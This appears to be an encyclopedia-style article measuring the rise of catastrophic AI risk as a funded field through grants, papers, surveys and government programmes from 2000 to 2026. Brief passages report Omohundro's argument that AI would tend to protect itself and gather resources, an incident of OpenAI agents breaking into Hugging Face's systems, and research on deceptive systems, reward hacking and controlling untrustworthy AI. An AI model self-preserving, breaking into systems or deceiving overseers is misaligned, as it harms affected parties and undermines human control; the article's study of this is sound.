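# Measuring How Catastrophic AI Risk Became a Funded Research Field

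## Legitimacy, its indicators and the small field of 2000 to 2013

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. In 2000 the subject had almost no money, hardly any papers and no official support. By 2026 funders planned to give more than a billion dollars a year to work on it, researchers presented such work at the main machine-learning conferences, and governments had opened offices for it. This change is visible in grants, publications, press coverage, surveys of experts and public statements. Counts of these often differ, partly because people disagree about what belongs to the subject.

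### Two senses of AI safety

The term "AI safety" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, it means research done to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The broad sense also includes work on reliability, fairness and robustness (how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs), as well as on other harms of current systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) call the narrow sense the Catastrophic Conception and the broad one the Safety Conception. They found both in use, sometimes within a single text. They argue that many researchers would endorse the broad sense if asked but work by the narrow one, treating bias or misinformation as marginal.

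Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the field to adopt the broad sense, because work on bias and work on loss of control both aim to prevent harm and a line between them looks arbitrary. Their advice is about how a field should think of itself, but the broad sense works poorly for tracing how one worry rose from obscurity, because engineers cared about reliability long before anyone paid for research on extinction.

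Two paper counts show how much the definition of safety matters. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one keyword from a list of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check each one. They defined safety broadly, including robustness, uncertainty and software verification. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, also used a language model to sort conference papers by title and abstract, but defined safety more narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.

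Silva then looked up the same papers in both sets. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had counted as safety, 27.3%, or about 514, met the narrow definition. Another 31.0% went into a class for the reliability and explanation of ordinary models, and 9.6% into ethics. The remaining 32.1% went into general machine learning, where "safe" and related words often have a technical meaning unconnected with catastrophe. The two schemes agreed far more about ethics, with Silva classifying 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers the same way. So the gap comes more from different meanings of "safety" than from careless sorting.

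The effect also changes the totals. Silva puts safety at 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025, while *Brainrot* (2026), which defines safety more broadly and covers a different set of conferences, puts it at about 12% for the same year.

Of the 2,182 papers that met Silva's definition, only 28 dealt mainly with scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk, or controlling untrustworthy models. Silva concludes that catastrophic risk is nearly absent from the field's peer-reviewed output. This seems too harsh. More than a third of the 2,182 papers are on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained network, and many researchers pursue it because they fear that a deceptive system could pass any test of its behaviour. Silva's collection also leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports. Still, the count varies widely with the definition,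 so a figure for "AI safety papers" means little unless the definition is given.

### What legitimacy consists of

The legitimacy of a research subject is the degree to which scientists, funders and officials treat the subject as proper to study and pay for. Because legitimacy cannot be counted directly, countable indicators such as dollars or papers stand in for it. These indicators bear on four different things.

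Attention means that people talk about the subject, whether or not they approve. Ridicule counts.

Endorsement means that people with standing call the subject serious, and it matters a great deal who they are. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain and studied the history of the field's promises. Galanos found that few specialists had taken part in the debates that shaped public opinion and government policy on AI. Well-known figures without technical training in AI had led those debates, some promising a utopia and others warning of the end of humanity. A celebrity's warning is therefore different evidence from a specialist's, even when the wording is the same.

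Resources are money and working time. A place in institutions means posts, departments, journals, conference tracks and government offices. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field affect what its members must read, how they judge each other's work and whom politicians consult as experts. They add that these effects grow stronger once journals, funding bodies and departments adopt the boundaries. A subject can probably survive a few years without headlines if it has a place in institutions, but may not otherwise.

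The five kinds of evidence match these four parts as follows.

| Evidence | What one counts | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Payments to named recipients, or a funder's yearly total | Resources; also the funder's own endorsement |
| Publications | Papers that reviewers accepted | Place in institutions; attention among researchers |
| Press coverage | Articles that mention the risk | Attention |
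| Expert surveys | Answers that researchers give in confidence | Endorsement in private |
| Public statements | Signatures, speeches, official declarations | Endorsement in public; place in institutions once an office or a law follows |

These should move at different times for several reasons. One is that some indicators are slower. A newspaper can respond to a book within days, but a researcher persuaded by the same book has to find a problem, do the work, write it up and wait months for reviewers. A change of opinion appears in survey data only when someone next runs a survey. The delay between a cause and its effect on an indicator is the indicator's lag, and any explanation of a shift has to allow for it.

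Different people also control the different parts. One rich donor can supply resources while every professor in the field stays away, and a government can open an office before much research exists. Public endorsement is also likely to come before papers, because signing a letter takes a minute and changing one's research topic can take years.

The parts are also not independent of each other. Several of Galanos's interviewees admitted to making slightly exaggerated promises to win funds, and some fitted their proposals to whatever governments were paying for. When that happens, more grants can lead to more papers even if nobody has changed their mind about the risk.

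### The early organisations

People worried about intelligent machines long before anyone organised to address the concern. The mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer ones, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make if it stayed "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, regards nearly all such thinking before 2000 as speculation that was later influential but had no formal theory or experiments to support it.

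The field's first organisation originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner, according to its own history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. ("Singularity" here means a hypothetical point at which technical progress becomes too fast to follow.) It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

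Burden thinks it is unclear exactly when the Institute turned from building such a machine to worrying about it. MIRI places the turn between 2000 and 2003, when Yudkowsky realised that giving a machine human values would be a problem in its own right. But the Institute continued to state its purpose on tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006 and changed the wording only in 2007, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field. "Around 2005" is a reasonable compromise. Yudkowsky had changed his mind by then, but the stated purpose lagged behind, even in an organisation with only a handful of people.

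In 2005 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Unlike the Singularity Institute, it was part of an established university, though it also studied threats to humanity other than AI. In 2003 Bostrom had described an AI that is told to make paperclips and does so at the expense of everything else. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. The same year, Yudkowsky contributed a chapter on AI to an academic volume on global catastrophes. The main professional society for AI researchers, the AAAI, held a panel on the long-term future of the field in 2008–09. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had been founded by 2013.

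Most outsiders who came across these ideas probably did so through the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference. The Institute launched it at Stanford in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, and admission was free until 2008. *Time* and the *Guardian*, among others, covered it. It is unclear how much of this attention went to catastrophic risk, because the programme included robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine, and Kurzweil was an optimist who expected people to keep control of what they built. A count of AI risk coverage that includes Summit articles will therefore include a good deal of general enthusiasm for the future.

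### Budget, size and reputation

American charities file yearly tax returns, which makes the Singularity Institute the best-documented part of the early field. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's reading of the returns for 2002 to 2009, reports that the Institute had a balance of only about $32,000 at the end of 2004, and that the research grants it had made up to then had gone to Yudkowsky. Donations rose from 2006, thanks to a few people. In 2007 three donors gave $323,000 between them: Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000). This surprised the analyst, who had expected a broad base of small gifts from enthusiasts. In 2009 the Institute reported a theft of $118,803, nearly a fifth of what it spent in 2010.

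For later years ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* reproduces the main figures from the returns. Three of the years give the scale.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Of which revenue from programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 | $158,891 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 | $295,086 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 | $1,203 |

Spending doubled in two years and then fell by nearly half. Revenue kept rising, so a historian who relied on expenses would date a retreat to the year when income was highest. Judging by the programme column, spending probably fell because the Institute stopped running the Summit, which had supplied all its programme income in the years up to 2009. The Institute sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University around the time it changed its own name. The end of the conference also ended its ticket sales and sponsorship,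 and presumably its bills. Some of the money in the 2010 and 2012 figures therefore paid for a public event, and the Institute's research cost less than its total spending.

No one counted the people in the field at the time. A researcher who stayed with the Californian group for a few months in 2009 later recalled about twenty people in the area who worried about AI, with many more commenting on the blogs they read. This is one person's memory and covers only that area, so it leaves out Oxford. The figure fits the financial accounts, since a budget of well under a million dollars could not have supported many more full-time staff.

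The field's reputation was poor. The novelist Vernor Vinge had written in 1993 that the singularity might bring human extinction. In *Our Final Century*, a book on threats to civilisation, the British astronomer Martin Rees put Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it. Burden relates that Rees compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Yet Rees took global catastrophes seriously, and about ten years later he helped to found the Cambridge centre.

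GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) gives a fuller view from outside the field, written at the time. GiveWell recommends charities to donors, some of whom had been asking about the Singularity Institute. Its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, replied that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". In the same post, he declined to recommend donating to the Institute. His response is a good reason to measure endorsement of the subject separately from the provision of resources.

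The reasons for the refusal are clearer in the comments below the post than in the post itself. Some readers argued that if human survival is at stake, even a tiny reduction in the risk outweighs anything an ordinary charity can do. Karnofsky thought this resembled "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward, which you cannot quite rule out. The philosopher Nick Beckstead objected that small odds are often worth acting on. A voter in an American swing state has perhaps one chance in ten million of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. Beckstead argued that a similar chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point should be worth at least as much. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but denied that it applied. A one-in-a-billion chance of averting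 a billion deaths would be worth paying for, Karnofsky wrote, if one had good reason to believe the number. The projects on offer had no such number, and no short-term results against which to check one.

Beckstead answered this too, arguing that one can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it exceeds some low threshold. Karnofsky could not name even a threshold. They therefore disagreed less about how bad the outcome would be than about whether anyone could tell useful work from useless work, and in 2010 the field had little evidence that anyone could. It was also unclear that lack of money was the main obstacle. By January 2012, when he still stood by the post, Karnofsky had interviewed the Institute and come away with the impression that it had no room for more funding, though its representatives later said it did. He went on to lead Open Philanthropy, the foundation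 that became the field's largest funder.

### Landmarks after 2013

The dates up to 2023 follow *Timeline of AI safety*, and the later ones follow official documents and reports that Silva cites.

- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that far surpass people.
- 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, gathers AI researchers in Puerto Rico; OpenAI starts work later in the year.
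- 2016: Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area, and the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the field a technical agenda.
- 2017: Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- November 2022: The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses and takes a large new funder of AI safety with it; OpenAI releases ChatGPT at the end of the month.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful systems.
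- November 2023: Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, sign a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in Britain.
- November 2024: Government AI safety institutes from several countries hold the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models.
- 2026: Yoshua Bengio and a large international group of experts publish the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

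## Adding up the money

Spending on AI safety in the narrow sense grew from about $1.75 million in 2014 to more than $100 million in 2024. Funders committed roughly $500 million in 2025 and expected to commit well over a billion dollars in 2026. No single set of accounts contains these totals, so researchers have to piece them together from grants databases, annual letters, government budgets and press releases. Two careful researchers can reach figures for the same year that differ by a factor of two.

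### Building a yearly series

The work takes five steps.

1. Choose a definition. Even the narrow sense of AI safety leaves open whether training programmes, policy work and outreach count alongside technical research.
2. List the funders: foundations, individual donors, governments and companies.
3. Pick one figure per funder. A donor total is everything a funder gave to the field in a year. An itemised grant is a recorded payment of a stated sum to a named recipient. The donor total already contains the itemised grants, so adding the two counts the same dollars twice.
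4. Assign the money to the year in which recipients spend it, which may be long after the announcement.
5. Remove regrants. If one fund gives to another, which then pays a laboratory, the money should appear once.

The definition probably matters most, as it did with papers. Estimates of what universities add to AI safety range from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The low estimate includes only academics who belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, while the high one also includes academics outside it. The definition also affects whether to count the roughly $268 million that investors have put into five start-ups selling AI security or interpretability tools. This money is best left out of a series about research on catastrophe, because the investors expect a return and most of the five companies sell protection against hackers.

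Regrants are common because the funders fund one another. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, got about 40% of its money in 2022 from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also supplied $5 million of the $20 million that America's National Science Foundation (NSF) set aside for safety research in 2023 and 2024. If the same proportions held in 2024, adding up all three funders' grants in full counts about $4 million twice. The error is small but would grow if more funds began regranting.

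### Estimates from 2014 to 2024

Seb Farquhar worked through most of these steps in a February 2017 article for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). He counted the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and left out mainstream computer science even where it might be relevant. If an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the proportion from its list of projects.

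The total for 2014 was $1.75 million, and MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute spent nearly all of it. The total rose to $3.28 million in 2015, as MIRI grew and a few company researchers took up the subject. It reached $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some explicit programme.

These figures depend heavily on when a grant is counted. The Future of Life Institute awarded research grants in 2015, but money takes months to pass through a university's administration. Farquhar therefore assigned none of it to 2015, 37% to 2016, 31% to 2017 and the rest to later years. If he had used the award date, part of the growth would have appeared a year earlier. Awards and spending can differ widely in a single year, as Open Philanthropy's records show. In 2016 it awarded $6.56 million for technical safety, by coincidence the same sum that Farquhar found the entire field had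 spent. Most of that was a grant of about $5.6 million to a new centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which spent only about $50,000 that year.

Farquhar's forecast for 2017 is $9.09 million in his table and $10.5 million in his text. Most of the gap comes from a blank in the table for "rationality", meaning courses in clear thinking that the Center for Applied Rationality ran partly for people in the field. Farquhar assumed elsewhere that the Center would spend $1 million. Adding that amount brings the table to $10.09 million and leaves about $0.4 million unexplained. The discrepancy mattered little after March 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, about three times the forecast for the whole field. Whether that grant counts as safety money depends on the definition, since it was general support for a company building advanced AI.

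The usual figure for spending on catastrophic AI risk in 2019 is about $40 million. This is a round estimate of what effective altruists spent, so it reflects their funding more than the total amount of research, and it probably misses most research inside companies.

For 2024 the funders' own records allow a fuller count.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2024, $ million |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 |
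| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn | 13.2 |
| NSF | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's one-off grants to outside researchers | 9.9 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 |
| LTFF | 4.0 |
| AI Safety Fund, set up by several AI companies | 3.0 |
| Manifund, a crowd-funding platform | 1.5 |
| Others | 1.0 |
| Total | 111.2 |

Several of these rows involve judgement. By this count, SFF gave $19.86 million to all causes that year, two-thirds of which was judged to be for AI safety. The Future of Life Institute had published no summary of its 2024 grants, so the $5 million is an estimate from the programmes it announced. The total leaves out research inside companies and nearly all government spending.

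Estimated spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $111.2 million in 2024, a factor of 63.5. That is almost exactly six doublings in ten years, or one every 20 months. Errors in the totals have a smaller effect on this average. If the true total for 2024 were twice as high, there would be seven doublings, and the doubling time would fall only to about 17 months. Taken at face value, the estimates show spending doubling about every 13 months between 2014 and 2019, then about every 41 months between 2019 and 2024.

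### The jump from 2024 to 2025

The funders' published figures for 2025, plus estimates for those that published none, add up to about $554 million. Compared with $111.2 million, this looks like a fivefold rise in one year.

Much of the rise comes from a change in what the totals include. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, accounts for $63.6 million of the 2024 total and $400 million of the 2025 total. The $400 million includes every public grant from two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks, while the $63.6 million covers a narrower selection.

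Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives figures for both years on the same basis. The funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, 2.1 times as much, to technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training people and helping organisations get started). Replacing the other figures with these raises the 2024 total to about $216 million and lowers the 2025 total to about $505 million, so the field received about 2.3 times as much in 2025 as in 2024.

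Even that slightly overstates the growth, because the lists for the two years include different funders. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, is on the 2025 list with $60 million but missing from the 2024 list, though it directed just under half as much that year. Adding it to 2024 lowers the growth to about 2.1 times. The $60 million may also be too high for AI alone. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* puts its 2025 giving at over $50 million, including work on nuclear weapons. SFF's $35 million for 2025 covers all its grants, whereas the 2024 count included only its AI grants. The 2025 list also omits the NSF and the Future of Life Institute, which understates the growth. These corrections partly cancel out, and the evidence supports a rough doubling at most.

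With the higher 2024 figure of $216 million, spending doubled about every 25 months after 2019 instead of every 41. Some of the apparent slowdown in those years therefore came from counting the largest funder too narrowly.

Technical research grew faster than the rest. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical safety grants at $46 million in 2024 and, after an open call for proposals, $157 million in 2025, or 3.4 times as much. The funder's growth rate over those two years therefore differs considerably depending on whether one counts only technical research or the whole field.

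### One funder, several totals

Coefficient Giving's figures for 2024 are a good test case for choosing one number per funder, since at least five are in use.

| Figure for 2024 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $28 million | Technical safety grants in its public database |
| $46 million | Technical safety grants, as the funder stated in March 2026 |
| Roughly $50 million | Commitments to technical safety research, as the funder stated in its review of 2024 |
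| $63.6 million | AI safety grants selected from the database by a broader rule |
| $168 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |

According to Open Philanthropy's review of 2024, the database also generally leaves out money the organization directs on behalf of donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. In 2025 they supplied over $200 million of a total of more than $1 billion. A researcher who relies on the database will therefore miss more of the money each year, even if the definition never changes.

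The review also shows that at least part of the weakness in 2024 was real rather than an accident of counting. Its author, chief executive Alexander Berger, wrote that the organisation had spent too slowly on technical safety. He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants, and thought the organisation had been slow to see that better AI systems were making technical work more useful.

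Totals over many years lead to a worse mistake, which is counting the same grants twice. Open Philanthropy's itemised grants to AI safety come to about $177 million in one compilation that runs to mid-2026, and its yearly donor totals come to about $304 million. The itemised figure is smaller because it includes only grants that someone has entered individually. Adding the two gives $481 million, nearly 60% more than the donor totals alone. The donor totals are better for a yearly series because they are more complete, but the itemised list is still needed to find out who received the money and for what.

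### Pledges and payments

The FTX Future Fund began giving in February 2022 and shut when FTX went bankrupt that November. Three totals are cited for its giving. The largest, about $160 million, is for pledges to all its causes, including AI. An estimate based on its grants database is that it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. The smallest total, $18.7 million, is for grants to named AI safety recipients.

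The largest total suits a history of what donors were willing to promise. Either of the smaller two is better for a history of research, though even these may be too high. The $32 million figure stops at the start of August because the bankruptcy process required many recipients to return gifts made after 11 August. The largest total is almost nine times the smallest, so a carelessly compiled series could show the fund as either a modest newcomer or the field's dominant donor.

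A donor's wealth is an even poorer guide to its spending than its pledges are. One forecast put the Future of Life Institute's spending for 2024 at $30 million. This figure was based on a gift of cryptocurrency worth $600 million on paper, assuming that the Institute could sell it for half that and spread the proceeds over ten years. The Institute's grant programmes that year came to about $5 million.

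The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, presents this problem on a much larger scale. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report on the foundation's tax filing. The stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of any other American charity, but the foundation awarded about $41 million in grants that year. Almost all of that went to community organisations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) mentions job training for young people, mental health support for veterans and lessons in using AI, so the foundation's entry for AI safety in 2025 should be zero.

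The foundation's contribution for 2026 is harder to judge because the reported totals cover all causes. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* repeats a promise to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in medicine, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, describe more than $125 million of grants for medical datasets, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists another $50 million for community groups, arts and local journalism.

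AI resilience is a mixed category. OpenAI says it includes biosecurity against both natural and AI-enabled outbreaks, independent testing of models, industry standards and basic safety research. The foundation's AI safety giving for 2026 may reach $250 million, extrapolating from the about $130 million in grants it had announced by mid-year.

Other parts of the 2026 total are just as provisional. The funders' expected giving adds up to about $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit. Longview's figure is based on the running total on its website, which rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year. Doubling that increase gives about $350 million, which assumes that the second half resembles the first. In March Coefficient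 Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, but by the autumn it was on track to commit over $1 billion. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

The funder has approved the grants that make up most of that billion, but organisations will spend the money over several years. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, goes to Resolution, a new research organisation that still has to hire people.

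When grants are growing this fast, the total committed in a year is much larger than the value of the work done in that year. If recipients spent half of each Coefficient Giving grant in the year of the award and half in the next, commitments of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and $1 billion in 2026 would pay for about $260 million of work in 2025 and $675 million in 2026. Farquhar's figures for 2014 to 2016 measure spending and the recent ones mostly measure commitments, so any series that joins them overstates the latest growth.

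Recipients' budgets are a useful check on the donors' figures, but adding the two together would count the same money twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments that the research organisation FAR.AI obtained in 2025. The supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, which are all already in the list of funders.

### Government money since 2023

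Until 2023 nearly all identifiable money for AI safety came from philanthropists and companies. In April that year the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and then, in 2025, the AI Security Institute. Other governments followed. Governments usually announce the cost of a whole programme, so the figures have to be divided by the number of years to estimate annual spending.

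| Programme | Announced sum | In dollars | Approximate yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| British taskforce and institute | £100 million | $125 million | $62 million, from a later budget of about £50 million a year |
| Safeguarded AI, at Britain's research agency ARIA | £59 million | $74 million | $15–25 million, if it runs for three to five years |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | $36.5 million | $7.3 million |
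| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million over four years | $19.7 million | $4.9 million |
| NSF safety programme | $20 million over two years | $20 million | $10 million, partly from Open Philanthropy |

Whether governments overtook philanthropists depends on the year chosen. If the British and NSF sums are counted entirely in 2023, governments provided about $145 million that year, compared with roughly $46 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from SFF. Spread over time, the British, Canadian and Australian programmes together come to about $90 million to $100 million a year, whereas Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million in 2025. Governments have become a substantial second source of money but have not displaced private donors. Their arrival probably matters more to the field's legitimacy than the amounts they give.

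Some government programmes include private money. UK AISI's Alignment Project has £27 million for research on making AI systems follow human intentions. Its backers include the Canadian institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. If a funding series assigns all £27 million to Britain and also includes all spending by the Canadian institute and Schmidt Sciences, those two funders' contributions are counted twice.

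The totals also depend on how safety is defined. DARPA, the American military research agency, spent $10 million in 2024 on a programme to protect AI systems against deliberately misleading inputs. This is safety in the broad sense, but worries about extinction probably had little to do with the programme, so including it would inflate the narrow series. The national institutes are harder to classify because their staff study both catastrophic and more ordinary risks, and their budgets do not separate the two.

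### What companies spend

AI companies employ many of the people who work on safety, but their accounts do not usually show what that work costs. Estimates therefore start with headcount:

spending = number of safety researchers × average salary × 2

The factor of two allows for payroll taxes, offices, travel and computing. It is a compromise between the ratios of total expenses to wages in two non-profits' tax returns, which were 1.6 at MIRI and 3.3 at Redwood Research. The formula, applied in 2023 to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture, gave $32 million a year (range $19 million to $54 million). Adding this to the $111.2 million of grants for 2024 would give a total of about $143 million for that year.

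Farquhar had used a simpler version for 2016, assuming $300,000 for each full-time researcher, including overheads and computing, which put companies' spending at $1.6 million. He also noted a flaw in every estimate of this kind. A researcher who moves from a poorly paid post at a non-profit to OpenAI may cost ten times as much, and measured spending on AI safety will rise by almost that amount, although the same person is doing similar work. Several leading researchers made such a move in 2016.

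The $32 million estimate is now certainly too low. Coefficient Giving, which competes with the companies for staff, reports that safety researchers at the large ones can earn millions of dollars a year. At a salary of $1 million, doubled as before, $32 million would pay for only 16 people. A hundred researchers would cost $200 million a year, and five hundred would cost $1 billion. Not everyone earns that much, so these are rough upper figures for a given headcount, but it would be surprising if the companies together spent less than a few hundred million dollars on safety in 2026. That would be comparable to what the philanthropists spend, though the estimate for the companies is much less certain.

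Spending on computing makes the total even more uncertain. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling systems smarter than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Nobody outside the company could put a firm price on the promise. Even the company's own accountants might struggle to say how much of the cost was for safety, because experiments on large models need a lot of computing power and often improve the product too.

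Company spending is best shown on a separate line. Including it in the main series would combine figures from published grants with guesses about salaries, and the guesses could soon make up a large part of the total.

### A few large donors

There are more funders than before, but very few of them still supply most of the money. Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of the $111.2 million total in 2024. Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it supplied about 70% in 2025, according to the corrected figures. It accounts for 56% of the giving that funders expect in 2026, and together with Longview and the OpenAI Foundation it accounts for 90%.

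There are also fewer independent sources of money than there are funds. Lightcone Commons, which opened in 2026, received its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the LTFF, among others. Tallinn is also the main donor to SFF, and the LTFF has long depended partly on Open Philanthropy. Having several funds still helps somewhat, because a researcher turned down by one can apply to another with different staff and different opinions. But if Moskovitz or Tallinn lost interest, several funds would shrink together. The field had already lost one donor's money suddenly when the FTX Future Fund ended.

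New donors could reduce this dependence but create another. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, cites Berger's projection that if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, fortunes made in AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Anthropic went public in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, and its founders have pledged to give away most of their shares.

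Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices. Redwood Research, for instance, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The worry applies more to future funding than to current funding, since Redwood's grant comes from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors made much of their fortune at Facebook. It is still serious, because a fall in AI shares could shrink the safety budget within months, and researchers who depend on donations from a company's founders may find it awkward to publish work that harms the company.

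### Compared with spending on AI as a whole

Safety funding has grown faster than investment in AI, but from a far lower base. According to Berger and Oehlsen in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, companies spent over $200 billion on AI data centres in 2024, nearly ten times as much as in 2015. This implies a little over $20 billion in 2015, or more than $6,000 for every dollar that went to AI safety. In 2024, companies spent about $1,800 on data centres per dollar of safety funding using the narrow safety total of $111.2 million, or about $930 using the wider total of $216 million.

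The comparison is rough. Data centres run commercial products as well as research, and the figure leaves out the salaries of people who build AI systems. The safety totals leave out research inside companies, and including it would narrow the gap somewhat. Neither omission is large enough to change the gap's order of magnitude.

Berger and Oehlsen cite a forecast that spending on AI data centres will reach $1 trillion in 2027. If safety funding stayed at the $1.8 billion that donors expect to commit in 2026, it would equal about $1 for every $560 spent on data centres, up from roughly $1 for every $6,000 twelve years earlier.

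## Counting papers, researchers and organisations

AI safety's share of the papers at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The field's workforce grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, counting two half-time researchers as one. The paper counts are more reliable, because conferences publish lists of everything they accept. The workforce figures depend largely on guesses from staff pages and probably miss much of the field.

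Counts of AI safety papers for 2023 range from about a hundred to several thousand, depending on where people searched, how they defined safety and how they picked out the papers. The three main ways to pick out papers are searching for keywords, grouping papers by their citations, and having a model read every abstract.

### Keyword searches

A keyword search counts the papers that contain certain terms in the title or abstract. It takes little effort, anyone can repeat it, and it can reach back decades. It misses papers that use different terms and includes papers that use the search terms in another sense. "Alignment" can mean fitting an AI system's goals to human values or, as Silva notes, lining up images.

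Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched for papers published from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics. These ranged from ethics, fairness and privacy to value alignment and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. They adjusted their queries in Scopus, a database of academic literature, until about 90% of sampled results were on topic, then ran the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar. They found that research rose markedly from 2015, mainly because of work on interpretability and explanation. They found hardly any work on AI policy before 2018. Reward hacking and interruptibility (whether people can safely switch a system off) received much less attention, though these topics have more to do with long-term risk.

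The 90% figure means only that a paper classed as being about explaining a model's decisions really was about that, and such a paper may have had nothing to do with catastrophe. The journal with the most technical papers in the collection was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and 929 papers had "fuzzy systems" as a keyword. Fuzzy systems are an older technique for reasoning with vague categories that plays almost no part in worries about advanced AI. Juric and colleagues also left out research on verifying AI systems, because they could not find a query that gave clean enough results.

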